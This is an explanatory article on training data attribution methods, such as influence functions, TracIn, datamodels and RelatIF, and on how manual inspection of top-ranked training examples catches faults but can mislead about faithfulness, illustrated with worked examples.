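# Checking data attributions by reading the top-ranked training examples: what it catches, how it misleads, and why it does not scale

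## Tracing a model's output back to its training data

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set for its contribution to one of the model's outputs, such as the label an image classifier assigns to a photograph or a sentence a language model writes. Researchers call that output, or the test input behind it, the query. Each score has a size and a sign. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use the standard names for the two signs, calling training examples that support the output proponents and those that work against it opponents. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, list practical uses for the scores, such as choosing training data, tracing a stated fact to its source, defending against planted examples and paying the people whose data a model learned from.

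Training sets run to millions or billions of examples, so nobody reads a whole ranking. To check whether the scores are good, a researcher usually reads the few highest-ranked examples alongside the query. Such a set of examples is a panel, and judging an attribution by its panels is manual inspection. A panel is plausible if a reader finds it relevant to the query. An attribution is faithful if its scores match what happens when someone changes the training data. Plausibility is much easier to check than faithfulness, which is the main reason people check that the panels are plausible and hope the attribution is faithful.

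### What would the model have done without this example?

Most of the field starts from a counterfactual, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put in roughly these words: how would the model's predictions change if it had never had this training point? Some notation makes this exact. Let $D$ be the training set, with $n$ examples, $z_i$ one of those examples and $z_q$ the query. Training on $D$ produces parameters $\theta_D$, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour. The loss $L(z;\theta)$ is a number that is small when a model with parameters $\theta$ does well on $z$. For a query, "doing well" can mean giving high probability to the output the model in fact produced, right or wrong. The leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on the query is then

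$$\Delta(z_i, z_q) = L(z_q;\theta_{D\setminus z_i}) - L(z_q;\theta_D),$$

the loss after removing $z_i$ and retraining, minus the loss of the original model. If the difference is positive, the model does worse on the query without $z_i$, so $z_i$ is a proponent. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the idea to text classifiers, has the same reading in plain words: there, removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

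The group effect replaces the single example with a set $S$:

$$\Delta(S, z_q) = L(z_q;\theta_{D\setminus S}) - L(z_q;\theta_D).$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd report that removing a set of related training examples together generally has a larger effect than the sum of their leave-one-out effects. Suppose five web pages state the same obscure fact. Deleting one may change almost nothing, because the model can still learn the fact from the other four, but deleting all five may remove the fact from the model.

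Nobody can measure these effects for every example in a large training set. Leave-one-out effects for all $n$ examples require $n+1$ trained models. Training is also partly random, so two models can differ on the query even when their data are identical, and this noise can easily hide the effect of removing one example. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of training runs needed to estimate a single effect to within an error $\sigma$ grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Researchers can run a retraining test, in which they remove or add some chosen examples, train again and measure the change in the output. For everything else they rely on estimates.

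### How the main methods score examples

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model, with no retraining. Koh and Liang took the technique from robust statistics. Instead of deleting $z_i$, they consider giving it a little extra weight in the average loss that training minimises, and they work out by calculus how far the best parameters would move. Deleting an example is the same as lowering its weight by $1/n$, so scaling the answer by $-1/n$ gives the estimated shift in the parameters after a deletion. A last step converts the shift in parameters into a change in the loss on the query:

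$$\hat\Delta(z_i,z_q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q;\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta).$$

The first factor is the query's gradient, which lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss on the query. The last factor is the training example's gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so its score is also near zero, whatever it contains. Deng and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of the method. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its role as the "resistance" of the other training points. The inverse shrinks the pull of $z_i$ in directions where the loss curves sharply, because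 the rest of the data holds the parameters in place there, and enlarges it in directions where the loss is flat.

Both the curvature and the loss matter in practice. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and recomputed the scores with parts of the formula missing. Without the Hessian, every training image with the query's label scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s like the query, but shaped so differently that they made the model less sure of the query. Dropping the training loss as well left only a scaled measure of pixel overlap, which tracked influence poorly.

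Sign conventions differ between papers, which often causes confusion. In the formula above, which follows Hammoudeh and Lowd, a positive score marks a proponent. Koh and Liang define their score as the effect of adding weight to an example, so a helpful example has a negative score, though they flip the sign in their plots. Anyone who mixes the two conventions will label opponents as proponents.

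The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is true of a deep neural network. Practitioners compensate by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, but the right size is hard to choose without a true answer to tune against. Hammoudeh and Lowd collect evidence that the accuracy of the estimates also varies with the network's width, depth and random starting point, and even with the query. They also cite Bae and colleagues, who found that on deep networks the estimate is closer to the effect of fine-tuning the finished model slightly than to that of retraining it from scratch. So even a perfectly computed influence function may not estimate the leave-one-out effect.

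TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does without the Hessian by following the model through training. The derivation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) starts from a single training step. A step on example $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t - \eta_t\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta_t)$. To a first approximation, that step lowers the loss on the query by

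$$\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_q;\theta_t).$$

Learning from $z_i$ also improves the model on the query if the two gradients point the same way, and makes it worse on the query if they point in opposite directions. The ideal version would add up these effects over every step that used $z_i$. Saving the parameters at every step would take far too much storage, so the practical version sums the product over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A positive total again means that $z_i$ is a proponent.

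As *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out, the shortcut assumes that the model sees every example once between consecutive checkpoints, and unusual examples with very large gradients get inflated scores. TracIn divides up the progress that one training run made on the query among the training examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd do not count it among the estimators of the leave-one-out effect. An example can get a high TracIn score for progress that other examples would have produced without it.

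Datamodels take the opposite route and retrain a great deal. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on the query, and fits a regression that predicts the output from the list of examples each model saw. In the usual linear form the prediction for a subset $S$ is

$$\hat f(S) = w_0 + \sum_{z_i\in S} w_i,$$

where $f$ measures how strongly the model favours the output and the weight $w_i$ is the score of example $z_i$. A simpler relative, due to Feldman and Zhang, compares the average loss on the query of the models that missed an example with that of the models that had it. Either way each model carries information about every example at once. For Feldman and Zhang's comparison, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, this means far fewer training runs than leaving out one example at a time. Both methods still need many more models than a developer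 of large language models could pay for. The same design also gives the field one of its standard yardsticks, the linear datamodeling score (LDS): the rank correlation between the outputs that an attribution predicts for models trained on random subsets and the outputs that somebody has measured.

TRAK tries to approximate a datamodel's result using only a handful of trained models. It treats the network as if it were linear around its final parameters, represents each example by its gradient, compresses the gradients by random projection and then solves the regression with a formula. Because TRAK computes its scores from gradients and an inverse matrix, Deng and colleagues classify it as a variant of the influence function and put datamodels in a separate family of simulators. Grouping TRAK with datamodels would also be reasonable, since they share a goal.

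The last family ranks training examples by their resemblance to the query. It does not estimate the effect of leaving an example out. For text, the usual choice is BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. For images, and often for text too, a neural network turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the method ranks examples by how close their embeddings are to the query's. If the embeddings come from the model under study, the ranking depends on that model, and quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, an introduction in a software library's documentation, counts such methods as a separate family of attribution methods. Researchers also use ranking by resemblance as a similarity baseline, which takes little compute and which more elaborate methods should beat.

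### Resemblance and cause

Someone reading a panel of top-ranked examples may want to know which training examples say or show the same thing as the output, or which ones made the model produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates these two questions and defines both.

Corroborative attribution compares the content of a source with the content of the output. A source corroborates an output if it contains the output word for word, paraphrases it, or logically implies it. The source doesn't have to be in the training set, and the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it. A footnote in an encyclopaedia is a corroborative attribution.

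Contributive attribution applies only to training data, and it compares the model with a counterfactual model trained without the source. The usual comparison measures the change in the loss, as in the definitions above. Worledge and colleagues also propose checking whether the meaning of the answer changes. Suppose a model says the diameter of the moon is "3,475 kilometers". If the model trained without a certain source would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the new answer no longer supports the old one. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, even if the loss changed a lot. This test is closer to what most people mean when they ask where an answer came from, but it requires the counterfactual model, or a good guess at what that model would write, and at the time of their paper existing attribution methods used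 the loss.

The two kinds of attribution can identify the same source. Worledge and colleagues suggest, as a possible test for memorisation, that a training source should both match the output exactly and have a large influence on it. But methods that estimate contribution sometimes give the top ranks to sources unrelated to the content of the query, which Worledge and colleagues regard as a real drawback for someone looking for the origin of a false claim. They are right about what that user needs, but the scores may still be correct, since a document that looks irrelevant may have changed the loss.

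Some pipelines mix the two without drawing attention to it. To save computation, one well-known study of influence functions in language models first selected training passages that share distinctive words with the query, then computed influence only for those. Worledge and colleagues note that every passage examined after such a filter must be related in content to the query. The relevance of the top-ranked passages is therefore no evidence about the influence scores.

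Finding text that resembles a model's output is still useful. A lawyer who checks a generated document against local law needs sources that support it, whether or not the model trained on them. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) describes users who want to avoid plagiarising a text they have never seen, or to check whether a source deserves trust. Finding the closest training text helps with both. The paper includes text similarity among the existing methods for attributing an output to training data, but acknowledges the complaint that "attribution" has become an overloaded word.

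At least one recent system openly matches output to training data by resemblance. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model they designed to be easier to interpret. For any chunk of its output, the system retrieves training chunks from an index of about 11 billion. It averages the model's internal representation over the chunk, uses a small additional network to map the result into the index's embedding space, and returns the nearest neighbours. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not estimate the effect of removing an example, because the inverse Hessian is infeasible to compute at this scale. They call the result "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

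The disclaimer is candid, but it sits in a section that opens with the question of which training examples are most influential, and a user who sees only the panel may never come across it. Madsen and colleagues' accuracy figure also concerns only search. They used 1,000 chunks from the index as queries and found the same chunk among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that searching the compressed index can retrieve what is in it. It does not measure how well the mapping from output to index works or how far resemblance tracks influence.

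### How panels became evidence

Manual inspection in its present form goes back largely to Koh and Liang, who used it with some care. They first compared their estimates with actual retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one query, removed each in turn and retrained, and the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not fully converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the top 100 images. They showed pictures only after these checks, and used them to teach the reader about two models whose predictions agreed.

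Koh and Liang compared two models that classified photographs as dog or fish, both trained on 900 images of each. One was Inception v3, a large image network, with every layer frozen except the last. The other was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, whose scores here decreased with raw pixel distance. Both correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish, and Koh and Liang showed the two most helpful training images for each model. Inception's images shared the distinctive features of a clownfish, while the support vector machine's matched the photograph only superficially.

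They also printed a photograph of a dog, because some of the most helpful images for Inception were dogs that looked nothing like the fish. Ranking those dogs highly was probably correct, though a reader who judges by resemblance would call it a mistake. With all but the last layer frozen, training the network amounts to fitting a logistic regression, and the estimates had just matched the results of retraining well on that kind of model.

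Later attribution papers used the panel for a different purpose, as evidence that a new method worked. They showed rows of top-ranked images beside each query, sometimes without a retraining test, and treated the resemblance as support for the method. Critics have dismissed this kind of evidence as an "eye test".

Manual inspection therefore has two uses today. The first is to find gross faults. If a panel consists of garbled text, or the same few examples appear for every query, something in the data, code or method needs attention, and a single reader can notice this in minutes. The second is to claim that a method is right because its panels are plausible. This needs much more support, because it assumes that plausible panels are a reliable sign of faithful scores. Koh and Liang's dog is a problem for that assumption, because it was an implausible example that very likely did help. BM25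 is a bigger problem, because it returns relevant documents for almost any query without using the model.

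## How to inspect an attribution, and the faults this exposes

Manual inspection is more useful when the reader decides beforehand what would count as a bad result and has other panels to compare with the method's own. The steps below use image classification as the example, but they work the same way for text, with passages in place of pictures.

### Write down the expected result

Before opening any panel, the reader writes down what it should contain if the attribution works. "Images like the query" is too vague. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing which influential examples to show a user, offers more precise categories. It sorts training examples by the sign of the score and by whether the example's label matches the prediction. A proponent with the same label suggests why the model chose that class. A proponent with a different label supports the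 prediction by contrast, because it helps the model rule out the alternative. Opponents can also have either label. The dog that Koh and Liang found helpful for classifying a fish supports the prediction by contrast, so a reader who had written "expect some dogs among the proponents" would not have called it a mistake.

A reader who hasn't written down what they expect to see can explain almost any panel afterwards. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe the most helpful and most harmful training images for queries from four image datasets. For a handwritten 0, the helpful images included some 6s, which they explained by visual similarity. For a photograph of a samosa, the harmful images included gyoza, which look like samosas. Both explanations may be right, since a look-alike from another class can help or hurt. But a reader who accepts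 look-alikes at both ends of the ranking can't use them to spot a mistake.

The reader also needs to know which output the scores are meant to explain. If a model calls a truck a car, the proponents of its answer should mostly be cars, and the proponents of the true label should mostly be trucks. A reader who mistakes one set of scores for the other will see a fault where there is none or miss a real one.

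### Draw the queries at random

How relevant the top-ranked examples look can depend heavily on the query. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and showed the five most influential training images for each of two test images. For test image 7196, an airplane, all five were semantically similar to the query and came from its class. For test image 1479, a bird, only three of the five were, and the top images included deer. The network and method were the same in both cases, so publishing only the airplane would have hidden the weaker result.

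Choosing queries by hand can easily produce this kind of luck, even without bad intent. Suppose only 30% of a method's panels look right. A researcher who browses 20 queries still has about a 96% chance of finding at least three good panels, enough to fill a figure. Basu and colleagues found that results varied more between queries on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Four of the top five images were similar to one query, while the top images for another were dissimilar to it.

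The accuracy of the scores also varies with the query. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues took the 40 highest-scoring training images for a query, removed each in turn and trained the model a little further. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.64 for the test image with the highest loss, but 0.25 for a test image with median loss. Using only hard queries, or only ordinary ones, would therefore misrepresent how accurate the scores are overall.

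So a program should draw the queries, with a recorded random seed. But if the model is right 95% of the time, a plain random draw of 20 queries will contain only one error on average, and errors are often what people most want to explain. It is better to draw, say, 12 queries from the correct predictions and 8 from the wrong ones, and to report the two groups separately. *AIDE* treats ambiguous predictions as a third case, and including a few of those is sensible too.

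### Choose panels that could embarrass the method

Most published figures show only the top of the ranking. The reader should also look at the middle, the bottom and a random sample. The bottom holds the opponents, where reversed signs and wrong labels are easiest to see. The middle holds examples with scores near zero, and these should look unremarkable. If they look as relevant as the top examples, the scores are not visibly sorting the data. The random sample gives the base rate at which an arbitrary training example would pass as relevant.

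Relevance may not fall steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom, because strong opponents often resemble the query. In Zhu and Cangelosi's experiments, the harmful images for the flower colt's foot included dandelions. The exact order in the middle of the ranking also deserves little weight. Basu and colleagues found that estimates for a small digit classifier were accurate for the 100 highest-scoring training images but much worse for images around the 30th percentile of scores.

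Two control panels come from outside the method. One contains the examples that a similarity baseline ranks highest for the query, which shows what similarity alone would have produced. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, treats similar and influential examples as different kinds of explanation. The baseline has to be strong, because a weak one would be too easy to beat. For photographs, that means using image embeddings rather than raw pixels. For text, the details of BM25 matter. In *Under the Influence*, a retraining study of influence functions in language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) kept the common function words that BM25 searches normally discard. Some of their paired sentences differed only in such a word, and BM25 could not have distinguished them without it.

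The other control is a random sample of training examples from the class the model predicted. If the query shows an airplane, five random airplanes already look like quite good matches. If the method's top-ranked examples look no better than that, they may reflect only the label.

A script or a colleague then shuffles the panels, gives them letters and removes the scores, because readers tend to favour the panel they know comes from the new method. The class labels stay visible, since they are part of each training example. The reader judges every example by one fixed rule, such as whether it shares the particular feature noted for the query, beyond its class. Without a fixed rule, the reader's standard changes, and a matching background colour counts for one panel but not for the next.

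Finally, the reader counts how often each training example appears across all the queries. This step is easy to skip because each query's panel can look acceptable on its own. If the same strange image appears in 12 of 20 panels, rather than only one, it reveals something about the method or the model.

### One inspection sheet, worked through

Suppose the sheet has 20 queries, each with four panels of five examples: the method's top five, the similarity baseline's top five, five random examples of the predicted class, and five random examples from the whole training set. That makes 400 judgements, 100 for each kind of panel. The middle and bottom of the method's ranking are inspected separately because the rule about shared features works poorly for them, since an opponent can be correct whether or not it resembles the query.

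The numbers in this table are invented.

| Panel (invented results) | Judged relevant, out of 100 | Distinct examples, out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Method's top five | 71 | 94 |
| Similarity baseline's top five | 69 | 98 |
| Random, predicted class | 38 | 100 |
| Random, whole training set | 6 | 100 |

The method does far better than either random panel, so the indices probably point to the right examples, and the ranking contains more than the class label. No single outlier appears to dominate the panels. But the method scores about the same as the similarity baseline. The two-point gap is well within the noise, particularly since the five judgements in a panel concern the same query and are not independent. The inspection therefore found no gross fault, but it gives no reason to think the method measures influence rather than resemblance.

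Both panels look fine to a reader, but this doesn't show that the method is only a similarity search. If the panels share 80 of their 100 examples, the method has mostly reproduced the baseline for these queries. If they share only 5, the two rankings differ on which examples matter most, and only a retraining test can show which is closer to the truth.

Other results would be nearly as hard to interpret, because the sheet, though good at catching broken attributions, is poor at ranking working ones. If the method scored 50 against the baseline's 69, it might be wrong, or it might be finding useful examples that don't look like the query. If it scored 85, its panels might be unusually plausible, or the baseline might be weak. Zhu and Cangelosi considered their panels consistent with human judgements of similarity on all four datasets, yet their linear datamodeling scores were only between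 0.43 and 0.50, out of a possible 1.

### Faults a reader can catch

**Reversed sign.** A reversed ranking often puts examples that look like the test example at the top, rather than obviously irrelevant ones. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) gave 20% of the handwritten digits in their data random wrong labels and trained a small network on them all. For a correctly labelled 5, nearly all the top proponents were 5s labelled as 5, and the top opponents were 5s with wrong labels. A reader who looked only at the images could miss a swap between the two groups, but the labels would make it obvious.

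This fault is easy to introduce because sign conventions differ. Zhu and Cangelosi give harmful examples positive scores, as Koh and Liang do, and define self-influence, an example's score for its own loss, with a minus sign in front, so under their assumptions it is negative for every example. They then describe finding wrong labels by sorting these scores in descending order. Taken literally, that would put the most suspicious examples last, so they presumably sorted by absolute value. In any implementation that assumes a positive definite Hessian, a quick way to check the sign is to use a training example as its own query. If positive scores mark proponents, its self-influence must be positive.

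**Misaligned indices.** The scores may be correct but attached to the wrong examples, for instance because the code shuffled the data between computing the scores and displaying the panels. The panel then looks like a random draw from the training set. But if the data are stored class by class, a shift of one position leaves almost every example in the right class, and a casual look won't reveal the error. Using training examples as queries also helps here, because each should rank at or near the top of its own results. In one of Schioppa and colleagues' ImageNet panels, the query was a training image and, as they expected, it was its own strongest proponent.

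**Duplicates and leaked test data.** Sometimes the top example is a copy of the query or another photograph of the same scene. The attribution may be correct, but the training set then contains a test image or something close to it. *Datamodels* (2022) describes a systematic search for such cases. For each CIFAR-10 test image, nine crowd workers saw the ten training images with the largest datamodel weights. For about 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers who reviewed the image judged that it had leaked into the training data.

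Overlap between training and test data is common, but its extent varies widely. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports images shared between the training and test splits of every dataset it examined. Identical images were usually below 3%, and near-identical ones reached 7%. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that about 93% of the validation images in one mapping competition were also in its training split.

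The similarity panel is often the better place to look for duplicates, because an influence function may rank a copy low if the model already fits it almost perfectly. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that a nearest-neighbour search over a model's errors on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, found 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set. Every copy had a different label from its validation image, so an influence function might well list it as an opponent of that image's official label. Removing the copies and retraining left accuracy the same or slightly lower. Finding a copy therefore proves that the split is faulty, but not that the copy raised the model's test score.

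**Wrong labels.** Mislabelled examples have high loss and large gradients, so influence functions tend to rank them near the top or bottom. When Schioppa and colleagues used a 4 labelled as 9 as their query, almost all of its top proponents were other 4s labelled as 9, which made the error easy to see. Self-influence finds such examples without a query. Zhu and Cangelosi used it to rank the original MNIST digits, with no planted errors, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous when they checked them by hand. This is useful for cleaning a dataset, but a matching check of the 20 digits with the highest loss would have shown whether self-influence adds anything to the loss, which takes much less compute.

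**The same few outliers can appear for unrelated queries.** These are often odd, blurred or mislabelled examples. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) offer three measures of this fault, all based on the panel of top-ranked examples for each query. An example's popularity is the share of queries whose panels contain it. The active domain is the number of distinct training examples that appear in any panel. Overlap is the number of examples shared by the panels of two random queries, divided by the number that appear in either one. On a dog and fish classifier like Koh and Liang's, with five examples per panel, the influence function panels included only 5.9% of the training set. The most popular examples usually had high loss, and many were hard even for a person to classify.

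Unlike the other faults, recurring outliers do not always come from a bug. A few unusual examples may really affect the model everywhere, in which case the scores are accurate.

### RelatIF and the digit that explained everything

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, trained a logistic regression on MNIST digits and computed the most helpful training image for each test image. In one figure, influence functions returned the same high-loss training image for several different test digits. The pattern also appeared in a network that guesses the language of a surname. The top proponents of the Russian name "Vasyukov" were Russian names such as Bakai and Jugai, all of which the network misclassified as Japanese.

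The reason is in the influence formula. With $g_q$ and $g_i$ for the gradients of the query and of training example $z_i$, and without the factor $1/n$, it reads

$$I_{q,i} = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

Giving $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the model's parameters by about $-\epsilon H^{-1} g_i$. An outlier with high loss tends to have a large gradient, so it moves the parameters a lot. Its score can be large for many queries even if that movement is only roughly in a direction that matters to each one.

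Barshan and colleagues changed the problem by limiting the movement. If the parameters may move by at most a distance $\delta$, which single example should one reweight to change the loss on the query the most? The limit allows a weight change of at most $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert$. Multiplying this by the size of the influence score, and dropping $\delta$ because it is the same for every example, gives the new ranking score:

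$$\frac{|I_{q,i}|}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}.$$

This is a cosine similarity up to a constant. It measures how closely the direction of the movement matches that of the query's gradient, regardless of the movement's length. To select a panel of proponents, one keeps the sign and takes the examples with the largest positive values.

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's loss instead of the distance its parameters move. It divides by the square root of the example's self-influence, $\sqrt{I_{i,i}}$. This version can also be used to check the code. If the query is a training example and the code uses the same positive definite matrix throughout, no other example can rank above it. If one does, something is wrong with the indices, the labels or the approximation.

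Barshan and colleagues then counted distinct examples over 10,000 test images for the logistic regression and for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Distinct training examples returned | MNIST, top 1 | MNIST, top 5 | CIFAR-10, top 1 | CIFAR-10, top 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Influence functions | 2,704 | 4,984 | 2,279 | 4,869 |
| RelatIF, limited parameter movement | 8,582 | 29,317 | 8,264 | 26,381 |
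| RelatIF, limited change in loss | 8,776 | 30,431 | 8,336 | 26,550 |

The examples also became more typical. On MNIST, the model gave an average probability of 0.168 to the class of the top examples chosen by influence functions, compared with over 0.92 for either version of RelatIF. The panels also looked much better. RelatIF returned names ending in "kov" for "Vasyukov", and red cars for a red truck that the CIFAR-10 network had misclassified as a car.

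These counts show that RelatIF removed the repetition. Although a low count is a warning sign, a high count doesn't show that a method found the right examples, because a meaningless random ranking would score even higher. Choosing one of the 60,000 MNIST training images at random for each of the 10,000 queries would return about 9,200 distinct images.

### Are better-looking panels more faithful?

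Barshan and colleagues ran a retraining test that helps with this question, though only on the logistic regression. For each of 100 random test digits, they removed the single top example according to each method, retrained with the same random seed and measured the change in loss on that digit. Removing the top example from influence functions raised the loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 and 0.0086 for the two versions of RelatIF and 0.0048 for a nearest neighbour. The standard errors were between 0.0023 and 0.0028, so the gap between RelatIF and influence functions could be noise.

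On this evidence, RelatIF's choices were no more faithful to the leave-one-out effect than the odd-looking outliers, and perhaps slightly less so. The outliers did affect the query, but removing them also changed the losses across the training set by more than ten times as much as removing RelatIF's choices. RelatIF's examples are therefore much more specific to the query, with little or no loss of effect on it. That may suit someone who wants to explain one prediction, but it would be a drawback for someone trying to find what is distorting the model. Barshan and colleagues similarly say that neither method is better in all cases and that a data scientist with suspect data may want to see both.

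The new panels also came closer to simply showing images that resemble the query, which a similarity control panel is meant to detect. On MNIST, between 26% and 35% of RelatIF's top examples were also among the query's nearest neighbours in pixel distance, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% for influence functions. On CIFAR-10 the overlap was only 2.6% to 5.6%, but pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity for photographs, and an embedding baseline might have shown more.

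Nematov and colleagues' work on class outliers gives a stronger reason for caution. They planted labelling rules in a set of text messages, for example that every message in French counts as spam, and checked that the classifier had learned them. They then measured the share of each panel made up of messages the rule applied to, including those that broke it. With five examples per panel, the share was 0.8 for influence functions and 0.3 for RelatIF. On the image classifier, RelatIF's panels were the most relevant by embedding similarity, at 0.76 against 0.52. Nematov and colleagues attribute RelatIF's poor result on the planted rules to the high loss of the messages that revealed them, particularly the minority that broke them. RelatIF ranks high-loss examples lower. Here its normalisation kept many of the messages a reader needed out of the panels, but the test doesn't settle which method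 is more faithful in general, because it measures the recovery of a known rule rather than the effect of retraining.

*AIDE* compromises by keeping outliers only if they are close to the query. This avoids showing the same digit as an explanation for every prediction, while still allowing unusual examples that are relevant. But because every example shown must resemble the query, a reader who finds the examples relevant has mostly confirmed that the filter works.

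Normalisation has nevertheless become common in work on language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses it to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating, and Sindlinger and colleagues scale their scores for the same reason. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a data selection method that uses cosines so that long answers don't rank highly because of the size of their gradients. In text, normalisation can overcorrect and favour short fragments. An inspector should therefore check whether the scores are normalised before reading any panel, and if possible print both versions. Outliers that disappear after normalisation may be the examples with the largest real effect on the model.

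## Why a training example can look right without having caused the output

A training example's effect on the output depends on its content, the rest of the training set, how far the example can move the model, and how well the model already fits it. Someone reading a panel of top-ranked examples can see their content but not these other factors. A regression small enough to work by hand shows how much an example's effect can differ from what its content suggests.

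### Eleven points and a line

The model is a line through the origin. It has one parameter, the slope $\theta$, and predicts $\theta x$ at input $x$. Least squares picks the slope with the smallest total squared error on the training points, which is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Suppose a least-squares line through the origin is fitted to eleven training points, ten at $x=1$, $y=1$ and one at $x=10$, $y=0$. Its slope is $10/(10+100)$, so it predicts 0.091 for the query $x=1$. Most readers would call the ten points relevant, since their input is identical to the query's, and the distant point irrelevant. But removing the distant point and refitting the line raises the prediction to 1, while removing one of the ten lowers it only to 0.083.

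| Points removed | New prediction at $x=1$ | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| One look-alike | 9/109 = 0.083 | −0.008 |
| The distant point | 10/10 = 1.000 | +0.909 |
| All ten look-alikes | 0/100 = 0.000 | −0.091 |

Removing the distant point changes the prediction about 109 times as much as removing one look-alike. The distant point also explains why the model predicts 0.091 at an input where every training example has the value 1. A panel of the examples that push the prediction up would contain only look-alikes, so it would seem plausible but omit the point that makes the prediction so low.

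The first row of the table gives the leave-one-out effect of one look-alike with the other nine still present, and the last row gives the group effect of all ten. The group effect is 10.9 times the single effect, so summing ten leave-one-out effects would slightly understate it. Even as a group, the look-alikes move this prediction only a tenth as far as the distant point does.

### Redundancy

The single effects nearly add up to the group effect here because the distant point holds the slope so low that the error on every look-alike stays large. Suppose we delete the distant point and instead add a weak penalty on large slopes, $0.1\,\theta^2$, to the squared error. The prediction becomes 10/10.1 = 0.990. Removing one look-alike gives 9/9.1 = 0.989, a change of 0.001. Removing all ten gives 0, so together they produce the whole output, and the change of 0.990 is 910 times as large as the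 change from removing one.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the general rule for linear regression. If the training set contains $c$ identical copies of a point, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch},$$

where $h$ is the leverage of each copy, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point's own label controls the model's prediction there. The ratio is always greater than $c$ and grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. The formula gives 10.9 for the first regression and 910 for the second. Not all groups behave like this. Hu and colleagues also construct pairs of points where removing both changes the prediction less than removing one of them.

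Hammoudeh and Lowd think redundancy is normal for large models trained on large datasets. They say single examples have a strong influence only in the tails of the data, where little else resembles the query, and that most predictions depend moderately on many examples. In the dense regions of the data, group influence is often approximately supermodular, meaning each further deletion from a group has a larger effect than the one before. In the regression with the penalty, the first deletion changes the prediction by 0.001 and the tenth by 0.909. They conclude that scores for single examples are a particularly poor way to understand most of what a model does. If they are right, a panel for a typical query may list five examples, none of which would measurably change the output if removed alone, even when the group they belong to produced it.

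One fix is to add up the scores of a group's members, which sometimes works reasonably well. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that, in retraining tests on logistic regression, the summed influence of large, coherent groups tended to underestimate their actual effect but still tracked it consistently. But *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) constructs a case in which a group's effect is exponentially larger than the sum of its members' individual effects.

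The sums are least reliable for the groups that make up plausible panels. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, deliberately built groups of similar examples, removed them and retrained, using six combinations of dataset and model. The rank correlation between summed influence and the measured effect ranged from strong on handwritten digits to near zero on the harder combinations. They then added a correction for every pair of examples in the group. For logistic regression with two classes, the correction for examples $a$ and $b$ is proportional to

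$$(p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\,\langle x_a,x_b\rangle,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1, $y$ is the label (0 or 1), and the last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, taking the curvature of the loss into account. Two similar inputs with the same label give a positive value, because they do overlapping work. Two similar inputs with different labels give a negative value, because together they fix where the boundary between the classes runs. With the correction, the rank correlation rose by up to 0.67.

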